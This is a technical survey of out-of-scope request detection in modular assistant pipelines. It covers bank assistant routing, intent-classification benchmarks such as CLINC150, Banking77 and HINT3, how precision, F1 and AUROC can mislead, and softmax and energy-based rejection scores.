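# Detecting out-of-scope requests in modular assistant pipelines

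## What a pipeline is built to handle, and what lies outside it

Out-of-scope detection is recognising that a user has asked an assistant for something it does not support. The problem is most acute in modular assistants, which divide their work among components called specialists. Each specialist handles a limited range of requests, such as payments or account questions, and a router chooses which specialist receives each request.

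Unsupported requests are normal in such a system, because few users know exactly what it can do. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) define them as requests that users may reasonably make but that match none of the system's intents, the fixed list of tasks it handles, such as "transfer money". They give the example of a personal-finance assistant that misclassifies an unsupported question as a supported one and returns an unrelated answer when it should have given a fallback reply.

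### One request through a bank assistant

Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, uses a conversational assistant as its main interface. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the assistant works. At the time, it had more than 50,000 users and processed about 80,000 transactions a month. A customer might type, for example, "Transfer RM10 to Mike".

The message first goes to a guardrails component, a language model that marks it as safe or assigns it to a category of violation, such as privacy or violent crime. A safe message passes to the intent classifier, which acts as the router. It picks one of six labels: payments, transaction history, account details, spending insights, general questions about the bank, and "chat", which covers small talk and off-topic messages. The payment label sends the message to the payment agent, a specialist that extracts the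 recipient, bank, account identifier, amount and reference, and generates a follow-up question if any are missing. The pipeline then makes a tool call, which passes structured data to other software, here the bank's backend. The backend checks the balance and transaction limits and screens for money laundering. The customer sees a summary and must approve it before any money moves.

No single step in this pipeline checks scope. The guardrails look mainly for harmful or non-compliant messages, the chat label collects off-topic ones, and the agent that answers general questions is instructed to decline anything outside banking and finance. If the assistant did not take loan applications, these checks would miss a customer's request to apply for a loan. The request is safe and concerns banking, so neither the guardrails nor the chat label should stop it. None of the classifier's six labels marks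 a banking request as unsupported. The closest is general questions, and its agent might explain how loans work or point the customer to the help centre.

Bank of America's assistant Erica, launched in 2018, has an older form of the same structure. According to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, Erica matches short messages to more than 700 intents, each tied to a curated answer or workflow, without using a large language model. A customer who asks to send Jorge $20 for last week's lunch triggers a payment workflow, which finds Jorge in the contact list, fills in the amount and memo, and presents the result for confirmation. Matching the text to an intent is the routing step, and the workflow acts as the specialist. Lazzaro (2026) reports in *Inside Bank of America’s ‘build once’ AI strategy* that the bank prepared for other models in 2025 by building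 a second-generation platform from Erica's architecture.

Newer systems replace the fixed list of intents with descriptions that a language model reads. *EREBOTS 4.0* (Pacioni, Calvaresi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework of this kind. Each specialist publishes an "agent card" listing its skills. The router, called the orchestrator, puts these descriptions and the recent conversation into a prompt, and a language model returns the names of the specialists to use. In one demonstration, a user asks the assistant to remember Italian as a preferred language and to convert 12 miles to kilometres. The orchestrator is meant to use two specialists at once, one to store the preference and one to call a conversion tool, and combine their output into one reply. If the model selects no specialist, the orchestrator answers by itself, so a request that no specialist covers can still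 get a fluent answer from a general language model.

Designers also differ on where to put the checks. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, place a separate gate before the router and its specialists. The experimental finance system in *HARP* (2026) has checks after the router. A transfer request goes through policy, risk, fraud and compliance agents, then a decision engine that approves or rejects it, before reaching customer service. Those checks concern whether a particular transfer should go ahead, and they help only if the router has correctly identified the request as a transfer.

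### The design envelope

A pipeline's design envelope consists of the requests that its developers built it to handle and its operator permits. A request outside the envelope is out of scope.

Both halves of the definition matter because the people who build an agent are often not the people who deploy it. In the Microsoft research report *Governing AI Agent Behavior*, Copty, Haiby and Hen (2026) distinguish between the purpose a developer designed an agent for, the role an organisation gives it, and the organisation's policies. In their running example, a developer builds a travel assistant to plan trips. The organisation deploying it limits it to customers travelling to France and bars it from making bookings or payments. The agent could easily plan an itinerary for Rome, but the request would be out of scope. When there is a conflict, Copty and colleagues rank policy first, then role,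 then the developer's design, and the user's wishes last.

A pipeline's scope can also change over time. According to CX Dive, Erica handled 200 to 250 intents at launch and more than 700 seven years later. Some requests that were out of scope in 2018 are therefore now in scope.

A request is far out of scope when the pipeline does not cover its subject at all. For a bank assistant, one example is "how are my sports teams doing", from the out-of-scope queries that Larson and colleagues collected. Near out-of-scope requests are also unsupported, but they share a subject with something the system supports.

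The near cases include requests for an unsupported task on a familiar subject. Erica sends customers a monthly summary of their subscriptions but cannot cancel one. In Larson and colleagues' data, sending a text to "mom" is a supported task, but creating a contact labelled "mom" is not. Someone who knew only that the system dealt with phones and messages could not guess which of these tasks it supported.

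A pipeline may be able to answer a request that it isn't permitted to answer. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark for assistants with restricted roles, includes instructions for a fictional "BankHelper" that may answer balance questions and explain card activation but may not execute transactions or give financial, tax or legal advice. A capable language model can write tax advice, so lack of ability won't stop it from doing so. Permission may also depend on who is asking. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, considers agents that answer questions from company databases, and treats unsupported scope and denied access as separate reasons to end a request early. Ahmed would enforce access rules outside the language model, so that nothing the model generates can widen the data a user may see. In a small synthetic test of 21 questions, an agent that turned questions directly into database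 queries committed seven access violations, and an agent with staged checks committed none. The test supports having the checks, but because both agents received the same ready-made interpretation of each question, it doesn't show how reliably a system could work out the scope of a request from a user's own words.

A request may exceed the limits of one specialist without exceeding those of the pipeline. Ryt Bank's payment agent handles one transfer at a time, so a customer who requests two has to choose which to process first, but can still make both. Likewise, the unit converter in EREBOTS cannot store a language preference, but another specialist in the same pipeline can. A specialist's refusal is therefore weak evidence that a request is outside the pipeline's scope, since the router may have chosen the wrong specialist.

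### Out of scope and out of distribution

An input is out of distribution when it is statistically unlike the model's training data. Researchers often use this as a proxy for being out of scope. The two overlap, but each can occur without the other.

Chua and colleagues give "tsfr 200 to bank acc" as an example of how customers really write. It is unlike the tidy English sentences a classifier might be trained on, but it is an ordinary request for a transfer. To handle such wording, Ryt Bank's developers trained their classifier on roughly 100,000 examples that included typos, slang and mixed languages. This brought the wording into the training distribution without changing what the assistant supports. By contrast, "I'd like to borrow 5,000 and pay it back over two years" is written in an ordinary style, and every word could appear in a supported banking request, but the request is out of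 scope if the assistant does not arrange loans.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which vary with the label a classifier must predict, and background features, such as genre or style, which are independent of the label. A background shift occurs when, for example, a system trained on film reviews receives book reviews. A semantic shift occurs when a system receives a new class of input, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system. The garbled transfer is a background shift and the loan request is mainly a semantic one, so an out-of-scope detector should flag only the loan request.

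Permission restrictions fit this scheme poorly. Two employees may type the same question about a client when only one of them has access to the client's file. Because the texts are identical, no statistical property of the text distinguishes the permitted request from the forbidden one.

### What a router can do besides routing

A router that can only choose among specialists will send every out-of-scope request to one of them. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports this result for an assistant with 150 handlers. It also reports results with a threshold, a score that separates accepted requests from rejected ones. With the threshold set to keep errors on in-scope requests near 5%, the system still accepted 31% of the out-of-scope requests.

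In *AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the router first chooses among four actions: call one agent, plan a sequence of several agents, respond directly, or escalate. If it chooses either of the first two, it then fills in the agents' names and the arguments to pass to them. Cheng and colleagues argue that forcing every request into an agent call risks invalid execution, privacy leaks and unsafe behaviour.

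AgentGate's two non-routing actions are rather broad. A direct response covers small talk as well as cases where no suitable agent exists, so "I can't arrange loans here" and an improvised answer about loans would both count as direct responses. Escalation covers requests that the system should reject or defer for reasons of safety, privacy, authorisation or policy, so it includes both outright refusal and referral elsewhere. AgentGate can also pass a low-confidence case to a stronger remote model, but this only changes which model chooses among the four actions.

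AgentGate has no separate action for asking the user a question, but some other systems can ask for clarification. Ryt Bank's classifier can flag unclear messages and generate a short request for clarification, and in EREBOTS a specialist can pause a task until the user supplies a missing detail. Questions help when a request is ambiguous but do little when it is clear and the system does not support it. If such a request conflicts with the agent's role or with policy, Copty and colleagues recommend refusing it or escalating it to a human reviewer.

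An assistant may hand a request over to a person even when it has understood the request. CX Dive reports that Erica connects customers who ask about managing a dead relative's estate directly with specialist staff, because the bank considers that the best course. According to American Banker, Erica also forwards the conversation to the employee, and the customer does not have to log in again. If the assistant wrongly rejects a request, a hand-over like this wastes less of the customer's time than a bare refusal, but it takes up staff time.

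### Measuring the errors

A detector makes a false acceptance when it treats an out-of-scope request as in scope, and a false rejection when it treats an in-scope request as out of scope. Out-of-scope recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the detector rejects. Precision is the share of its rejections that are correct. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low.

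Suppose that a bank assistant receives 10,000 requests and that its detector has 75% recall and wrongly rejects 5% of in-scope requests. The results depend heavily on how many of the 10,000 are out of scope:

| | 1,000 out of scope | 200 out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests caught | 750 | 150 |
| Out-of-scope requests missed | 250 | 50 |
| In-scope requests wrongly rejected | 450 | 490 |
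| Precision | 62.5% | 23.4% |
| F1 | 68% | 36% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Precision falls when out-of-scope requests are rarer because there are fewer to catch, while the detector still wrongly rejects the same share of the much larger group of in-scope requests. If q is the fraction of requests that are out of scope, R is recall and f is the false-rejection rate, precision equals qR / (qR + (1 − q)f). To restore 62.5% precision with only 200 out-of-scope requests, the developers would have to cut false rejections from 5% to about 0.9% without losing recall. Precision or F1 on a test set is therefore a poor guide to performance in a live service unless the two have a similar mix of requests.

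The 150-handler system accepted 92% of in-scope requests and rejected 69% of out-of-scope ones. At those rates, 10,000 requests with 1,000 out of scope would produce 690 correct rejections and 720 false ones, a precision of 49%.

Larson and colleagues report recall rather than precision. They reason that a false acceptance gives the user a completely wrong response, while a false rejection only prompts the user to try again or explains what the system supports. That seems right for a chatbot that answers rejected requests with a line of text. It is less clearly right for a service that passes them to staff. In the right-hand column of the table, staff would receive 490 customers the assistant could have served and 150 it could not. In a payment pipeline with a confirmation step, the customer also has a chance to stop a false acceptance before it does damage.

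A stricter threshold catches more out-of-scope requests, which raises recall, but it also falsely rejects more in-scope ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen out-of-scope request a higher out-of-scope score than a randomly chosen in-scope one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. AUROC does not depend on how common out-of-scope requests are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it does not give the number of errors at the threshold an operator uses.

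A detector can also earn a high AUROC for the wrong behaviour if the test treats every out-of-distribution input as one to catch. Arora and colleagues trained models on film reviews and used business reviews as the out-of-distribution inputs. A detector based on how unlikely the text was under a language model reached an AUROC of 0.987, while one based on the classifier's confidence reached only 0.575. Yet the classifier identified the sentiment of the business reviews with 94.4% accuracy, slightly better than its 93.8% on film reviews. If the system's job was to sort reviews by sentiment, the first detector would have been rejecting inputs that the classifier handled well.

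## How detection is tested, and what the scores leave out

A test of out-of-scope detection needs requests that the assistant does not support. Researchers get them in two main ways. Some collect them on purpose. Others take an existing set of labelled requests, remove some intents from the training data, and count requests for those intents as out of scope in the test. Some tests for language-model agents, such as OffTopicEval, instead define the scope through written instructions.

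### Collecting unsupported requests

Larson and colleagues released the best-known collection, CLINC150, in 2019. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) still calls it the standard benchmark for intent classifiers that must reject out-of-scope requests. CLINC150 contains 22,500 in-scope queries, 150 for each of 150 intents, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. The intents cover ten subject areas, including banking, travel and cooking.

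Crowd workers wrote the queries for $0.20 a task. They first wrote questions and commands for an artificial assistant on a given subject, and the researchers grouped these into intents. In further tasks, workers wrote more examples of each intent. Some of the out-of-scope queries came from workers who tried to write a query for one of the 150 intents but wrote one that matched none of them. Workers wrote the rest in response to prompts on topics that the researchers found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. No prompt contributed more than four queries, which kept the collection varied.

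Only about 69% of the queries that workers wrote for those prompts were actually out of scope. With 150 intents, it is easy to ask for something supported by accident, so people who knew the whole list had to check the queries by hand. This manual checking is the main drawback of the design, and it explains why CLINC150 has few out-of-scope queries. There are 1,000 in the test set, alongside 4,500 in-scope queries, and only 100 each for training and tuning.

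Larson and colleagues compared three ways of rejecting a query. A developer can train the classifier with a 151st class of out-of-scope examples, reject any query the classifier labels with confidence below a threshold, or first use a separate classifier to decide whether the query is in scope. The table gives the main results. BERT is a language model that developers adapt to classification with further training, and Rasa is a platform for building assistants.

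| Method | Classifier | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 100 out-of-scope training queries | BERT | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Confidence threshold | BERT | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Extra class, 250 out-of-scope training queries | BERT | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Extra class, 250 out-of-scope training queries | Rasa | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| Separate in-or-out classifier, 250 out-of-scope training queries | Small neural network | 90.1% | 52.8% |

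BERT recognised in-scope queries almost perfectly but missed about half of the out-of-scope ones. Replacing the extra class with a threshold caught 120 more of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries but caused roughly 30 more errors on the 4,500 in-scope ones. Rasa had the highest recall, but its in-scope accuracy was almost six points below BERT's. The threshold results were also erratic. When the researchers halved the in-scope training data, BERT's recall rose to 58.9%, while Rasa's fell from 31.2% to 1.0%.

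Scores have risen considerably since then, mainly with large language models. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude caught 85.6% of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, caught 58.1%, about the same as BERT in 2019, and a classifier based on word frequencies caught 36.4%.

The F1 scores in the same comparison, 85.0 for Claude and 73.0 for RoBERTa, imply that about 84% of Claude's rejections were correct (its precision), against 98% of RoBERTa's. For every 1,000 out-of-scope queries in the test, Claude caught 856 and wrongly rejected about 160 in-scope queries, while RoBERTa caught 581 and wrongly rejected about 11. A stricter threshold would have raised RoBERTa's recall, so part of the gap between 58% and 86% may come from Claude's greater readiness to reject queries.

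Some results on CLINC150 do not concern rejection. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which tests ways of sorting texts into categories, keeps the out-of-scope queries as a "none" category but notes that two earlier papers on the same task discarded them.

### Hiding known intents

Many intent datasets have no out-of-scope requests, but researchers can still use them to test detection by hiding some of the intents during training. In *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020) kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents for training (the known-intent ratio). They removed the other intents from the training data and labelled them all "open" in the test. The detector had to reject the open requests and assign the rest to the right intents. The published scores are averages of ten runs at each ratio. Xu and colleagues used the same three ratios in 2026.

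Both groups ran the test on CLINC150, Banking77 and StackOverflow. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced Banking77, which has 13,083 customer-service queries in 77 banking intents. The distinctions between intents are fine enough that a top-up that failed and a top-up that went through and was then reversed are separate intents. StackOverflow consists of 20,000 titles of technical questions in 20 classes. People wrote those titles for other people, so the dataset is closer to a test of recognizing topics than of recognizing requests to an assistant.

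Hiding intents takes little work, and the hidden requests come from the same source as the known ones, so a detector can't score well just by noticing a change of style. Larson and colleagues objected that the unknown requests in such tests come from a few coherent classes that differ substantially from the known ones, while real users' unsupported requests are more scattered.

The ratio also determines how much of the test is out of scope, which strongly affects the F1 score. Banking77's test set has 40 queries for each intent, so if researchers hide three-quarters of the intents, three-quarters of the test queries are out of scope. A program that rejected every query would then have 75% precision and 100% recall. The table compares that program with Zhang, Xu and Lin's detector, which learns a boundary around each known intent.

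| Known-intent ratio | Test queries out of scope | F1 from rejecting everything | F1 of the learned boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 75% | about 86 | 84.6 |
| 50% | about 50% | about 67 | 78.4 |
| 75% | about 25% | about 40 | 66.5 |

The detector's F1 is highest at the 25% ratio, but rejecting every request would score slightly higher there. Its F1 is lowest at 75%, where it beats rejecting everything by about 27 points. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, most detectors' scores also fell as the ratio rose, although a plain confidence threshold scored higher at 75% than at 25% on all three datasets. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to known intents crowding closer to the unknown ones. That may well contribute, but F1 would tend to fall anyway as out-of-scope requests became rarer.

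A program that rejected everything would catch every unknown request but classify no known request correctly, so scores on unknown requests need to be reported with scores on known intents. On CLINC150 with 75% of intents known, Xu and colleagues' detector beat the learned boundaries on unknown requests, with an F1 of 87.1 against 84.9. But its average F1 on known intents was 66.3, against 89.0, and its overall accuracy was seven points lower. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the small models that sort requests after the gate accepts them, and suggest replacing those models. They may be right, but known-intent F1 also falls when the gate rejects valid requests, and the published scores do not separate the two causes.

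Results carry over poorly from one dataset to another. In Xu and colleagues' comparison at the 25% ratio, a detector that looks for similar training examples had an out-of-scope F1 of 93.6 on CLINC150 and 15.3 on StackOverflow.

### Near and far requests

A bank assistant that rejects a question about television listings may still accept a request for a banking service it does not offer. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) argued that the usual tests mostly measured the easier task, rejecting unrelated requests. They read 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries and found four about banking and none about credit cards. Larson and colleagues had described their out-of-scope queries as often similar in topic to the in-scope ones. Both descriptions can be true, because a query may be close to one of the collection's other eight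 subject areas. But for a developer testing a banking assistant, nearly all of the out-of-scope queries are on unrelated topics.

Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues therefore built tests with near requests. They took 15 intents from each of CLINC150's banking and credit-card areas, and in each area hid five that resembled the other ten. For instance, the banking assistant could report a bill's amount but not its due date. They also hid 27 of Banking77's 77 intents. They used CLINC150's original out-of-scope queries as far requests. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, the strongest model overall, after training on five examples per intent.

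| Test | Far: recall | Far: in-scope accuracy | Near: recall | Near: in-scope accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, banking | 97.0% | 83.8% | 78.4% | 83.8% |
| CLINC150, credit cards | 96.7% | 81.2% | 86.8% | 64.5% |
| Banking77 | 93.9% | 62.1% | 83.1% | 43.0% |

In the banking test, the detector missed about 22% of out-of-scope requests, up from 3%. Recall fell less in the other two tests, but only because the detector rejected or misclassified many more supported requests. On Banking77, it handled fewer than half of the supported requests correctly. These models had very little training data. Increasing it to ten examples per intent helped, but out-of-scope requests that resembled supported ones remained harder to detect.

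Precision in the banking test also fell, from 92.9% for far requests to 78.6% for near ones, but this exaggerates the difference because most of the fall comes from having fewer near requests to catch. The test had 1,000 far requests and 350 near ones, with the same 500 in-scope requests each time. Both precision figures imply about 75 false rejections.

Shared words, such as "bill" in requests about amounts and about due dates, do not seem to explain most of the confusion. When Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues blanked out the most common words that the confused intents shared, most of the errors remained. One query about a water bill was still classified as a request for the bill's balance, with a confidence of 0.84, after "bill" and several other words were removed.

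Near requests are still harder to detect than far ones with newer methods. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a detector that tracks how a language model's internal features change from layer to layer. It performed much worse on near requests, and it failed on CLINC150, whose intents were finer-grained than the features it relied on.

### Choosing the threshold

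The same credit-card classifier had an in-scope accuracy of 81.2% when tested with far out-of-scope requests and 64.5% with near ones, although the in-scope queries didn't change. The scores differ because Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each kind of out-of-scope request, using development data that contained that kind. An operator has to choose one threshold for all traffic without knowing which kind will arrive, so the published pairs of scores are better than a single threshold could be expected to achieve on both kinds.

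Other tests give detectors similar help. Larson and colleagues set their thresholds on validation data that included 100 out-of-scope queries from the same collection effort as the test. Xu and colleagues used some out-of-scope samples to choose one boundary width for CLINC150 and another for the other two datasets. They argue that this did not affect the results, because the samples were distributed differently from the test requests. Even so, a developer with no out-of-scope examples could not have chosen the widths this way.

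An untuned threshold can make a baseline look weaker than it is. Zhang, Xu and Lin's learned boundaries have the advantage of needing no out-of-scope examples, but they were compared with a plain confidence detector whose threshold was fixed at 0.5. At the 25% ratio on Banking77, that detector's out-of-scope F1 was 41.4, less than half of what it would have scored by rejecting every request. A higher threshold would probably have given a much better score.

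*Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes an IBM platform that more than 10,000 customers use to build chatbots. Few of the designers are machine-learning specialists. By default, the platform rejects requests that score below 0.2, and only a small fraction of designers try to change this threshold. For such users, a detector's performance at its default threshold matters more than its performance at the best possible one.

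The same team tested its detector on eight public datasets and obtained an AUROC of 0.926. Despite this high score, the detector accepted 27.2% of out-of-scope requests when the threshold was loose enough to accept 95% of in-scope ones, a setting that many operators would find reasonable. The team reported this error rate as FPR95.

Even this may be optimistic, because the benchmark treats some ordinary intents as out of scope and includes examples of them in the training data (3,700 for CLINC150). An operator can supply examples only of the unsupported requests it expects.

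### Requests from live chatbots

Crowd workers who follow prompts may not write as customers do. *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) uses test requests collected over 15 days from three working chatbots, SOFMattress (mattresses), Curekart (fitness supplements) and Powerplay11 (online gaming). For the training queries, experts studied past customer messages and tried to imitate them. Each chatbot had between 328 and 600 training queries, far fewer than CLINC150 has.

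The best systems answered only a little over 70% of the test queries correctly. Even with the threshold set so low that the systems rejected very little, the best in-scope accuracy was between 66.5% and 84.0%, depending on the chatbot. Similar systems had scored above 90% on CLINC150.

Many of the unsupported requests were near ones. Customers of the mattress shop asked how it could deliver during a Covid lockdown. The chatbot had no intent for this question, but it had one for checking whether the shop delivered to a given postcode, and all four commercial platforms tested chose that intent. Qian and colleagues later included HINT3 in their benchmark and counted all of its original out-of-scope requests as "far", meaning outside the chatbot's subject, so the benchmark's score for far requests includes questions about mattress deliveries.

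Out-of-scope requests were also common, making up 42% of the test set for SOFMattress, 54% for Curekart and 72% for Powerplay11, compared with 18% for CLINC150. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) gives the Powerplay11 share as about 68%, but the published counts are 708 out of 983, or 72%.

With so many unsupported requests, a detector can score well by rejecting too much. Zaera and colleagues compared their system with an earlier two-step detector on Powerplay11. The earlier detector caught 95.0% of out-of-scope requests but handled only 41.1% of in-scope ones correctly. Their system caught fewer out-of-scope requests (74.8%) but handled more in-scope ones correctly (55.7%). The earlier detector still had a higher overall F1, 0.739 compared with 0.710.

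Which system gets more requests right depends on the share that are out of scope. If 72% are out of scope, the earlier detector gives the right result for about 80% of all requests and Zaera and colleagues' system for about 69%. If only 10% are out of scope, the figures are about 46% and 58%. Zaera and colleagues' system does better when the out-of-scope share is below roughly 42%.

It is hard to tell how typical the HINT3 shares are. The test contains only the first message of each conversation, when a customer may know least about what the chatbot does. Zaera and colleagues also labelled 6,492 real messages from an assistant in commercial use. On these messages, a fine-tuned language model caught about 70% of the out-of-scope requests, but about half of its rejections were wrong. The messages have not been released, so other researchers cannot test detectors on them.

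### Disputed labels

Every score relies on someone having correctly decided which requests are in scope. For HINT3, two annotators agreed on 73% to 80% of the queries, and experts settled the rest. Arora and colleagues attribute the disagreement to unclear definitions of the intents, some of which overlapped. When people who know the list of intents disagree this often, a difference of a few points between two detectors may reflect the annotators' choices.

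One of HINT3's labelling rules also mixes up language and scope. The training queries were all in English, and the annotators marked any query in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out of scope. That made sense for chatbots that supported only English, but a multilingual assistant would lose marks for correctly understanding and answering such a query.

Banking77 has a different problem, mislabeled queries. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) used two automated methods to flag more than 1,400 of its 10,003 training queries (14%) as possible errors. Removing them raised a classifier's F1 from 0.878 to 0.920. Part of that gain may be artificial. They did not check every flagged query by hand, and they cross-validated within each version of the dataset, so removing confusing queries made the test easier as well as the training data cleaner.

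Inconsistent labels in Banking77 are a problem for tests that hide intents. Four example queries ask, in slightly different words, when a new card will arrive or how it is progressing, but the dataset files them under card arrival, card delivery estimate, lost or stolen card, and contactless payments not working. In the Banking77 test that Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues built, card arrival is a known intent and the other three are hidden, so a detector that treats the four queries alike has to get some of them wrong. Labels like these probably cause some of the difficulty of near requests on Banking77.

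CLINC150's creators drew the line between in-scope and out-of-scope requests more carefully. Ying and Thomas proposed running the same checks on CLINC150 but reported no results.

### Conversations, other languages and mixed requests

CLINC150, Banking77 and HINT3 all present one message at a time, mostly in English. In a conversation, whether a message is in scope can depend on what came before. "Can you cancel it?" might be in scope after a question about a card order and out of scope after one about a subscription.

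Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, tested detectors on conversations between several people. One dataset, MIntRec2.0, comes from television shows and has 30 intents. The researchers gave BERT each line together with the three lines before it. BERT's out-of-scope F1 was 49.4, higher than any large language model's, but it identified only 10.5% of the in-scope lines correctly, presumably because it rejected most of them. On the full test, people were 60.4% accurate and the best model about 36%. Since even people found the labels hard to apply, the test may measure the ability to read a television script more than knowledge of what an assistant supports.

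The other dataset, MPGT, is closer to a real service, with 29 conversations between visitors and a receptionist robot in a hospital, covering eight intents. A combination of BERT and Llama-3, an open language model from Meta, had an overall accuracy of 75.0% but an out-of-scope F1 of zero, meaning it caught none of the unsupported requests. The overall accuracy doesn't show this failure. The test set is also tiny. The published percentages are consistent with 160 messages, 27 of them out of scope, so catching one more would raise recall by almost four points.

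Researchers have built several intent datasets in other languages, often by translating English ones. *Intent Classification on Low-Resource Languages with Query Similarity Search* (2025) uses two of these, MultiATIS++ in nine languages and MASSIVE in 50. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026), this reliance on translation leads to a focus on Western concepts. The paper also describes a French and Wolof dataset with translated Banking77 queries and warns that labelling errors in Banking77 may have biased its results.

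Banking77 has no out-of-scope requests, so its translation has none either unless someone adds them or holds out some of its intents. A translation also can't show which unsupported services people in Senegal would ask a bank for. Datasets that start from local usage could help with that. *INJONGO* (Yu, Alabi and colleagues, 2025) presents a multicultural intent dataset for 16 African languages.

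Spoken requests add transcription errors. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* includes a test with background noise. At the loudest level, where the mean word error rate was 28.9%, the word-frequency classifier's score fell to 80.0 and Claude's was 92.5. Requests garbled this way may be out of distribution but still in scope.

Tests that give each message a single label, such as CLINC150 and Banking77, handle mixed requests poorly. A customer might write "send Mike RM10 and get me a loan for the rent" to an assistant that makes transfers but does not arrange loans. A router gets full marks for making the payment and ignoring the loan if the label is "transfer", or for refusing the whole message if the label is "out of scope". An assistant that made the transfer and explained that it could not arrange the loan would serve the customer better. To reward that, a test would have to label the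 two parts separately and score what the assistant did with each.

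## Rejecting a request when the classifier is unsure

The simplest out-of-scope detector uses only the classifier that already does the routing. Suppose a bank assistant has three intents, payments, transaction history and account details. For each message, the classifier calculates one score per intent, such as 4, 1 and 0. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, then divides each result by their total, 58.3. Payments therefore gets a probability of about 0.94. The detector compares the highest probability with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, this message goes to the payment specialist, while a message with a highest probability of 0.6 gets a fallback reply.

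*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested this method on images, text and speech. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts and used the other five as unknowns. The AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.92 and 0.95 in two similar tests on Reuters news stories.

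The probabilities were misleadingly high for posts on the five unknown newsgroup subjects. The highest probability averaged 0.65 across these posts, so at least 30% of them scored above 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the highest probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own but still useful for ranking inputs, because unknown inputs tend to score lower than correctly classified ones. This tendency is often too weak to detect unknown inputs reliably, as BERT's threshold results on CLINC150 showed.

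### Why a classifier can be confident about an unknown request

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1 across the three known intents. A probability of 0.94 for payments therefore means that payments is the likely intent if the message belongs to one of them, but it does not give the probability that the message belongs to any of them.

Ordinary training doesn't fix this because every training message has a known intent, so the classifier learns only the features that separate those intents. A loan request that mentions an amount and paying it back may share some features with payments and almost none with the other two intents, which gives payments a clearly higher score. The exponential function also magnifies modest differences in score, so an intent that scores three points higher than another becomes about 20 times as probable. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier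 of handwritten digits, the highest probability it assigned averaged 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a more general result for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. Such a network divides the input space into regions and calculates each score as a linear function within a region. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to the scaling. For almost every starting input, the highest probability therefore approaches 1.

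The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that images do not meet this condition. Language models such as BERT are also not ReLU networks of the kind they studied. The theorem therefore does not predict how a bank's classifier will treat a loan request, but it does show that a network's confidence does not have to fall as inputs become less familiar.

### Energy scores

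Subtracting 10 from all three scores in the bank example leaves the highest probability at 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But the new scores of −6, −9 and −10 could mean that the message matched none of the intents well. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that also reflects how high the scores are. They define the energy of an input as minus the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials. Low scores give high energy, and the detector rejects inputs with high energy.

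| Scores for the three intents | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | −4.1 |
| −6, −9, −10 | 0.94 | 5.9 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.50 | −4.7 |

The last row represents a message that matches both payments and transaction history. A softmax threshold would probably reject it, although it looks like a supported request that needs a clarifying question. Its energy is the lowest in the table, so an energy threshold would accept it.

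Liu and colleagues tested the energy score only on images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, switching from softmax to energy cut the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9 to 91.9, and it fell on two of the six sets of unfamiliar images. Training on examples of unfamiliar images reduced the share accepted much further, to 8.5% with a softmax-based method and 3.3% with an energy-based one. Those examples came from a large, varied collection of web images, and a bank has no equally obvious source of unsupported requests.

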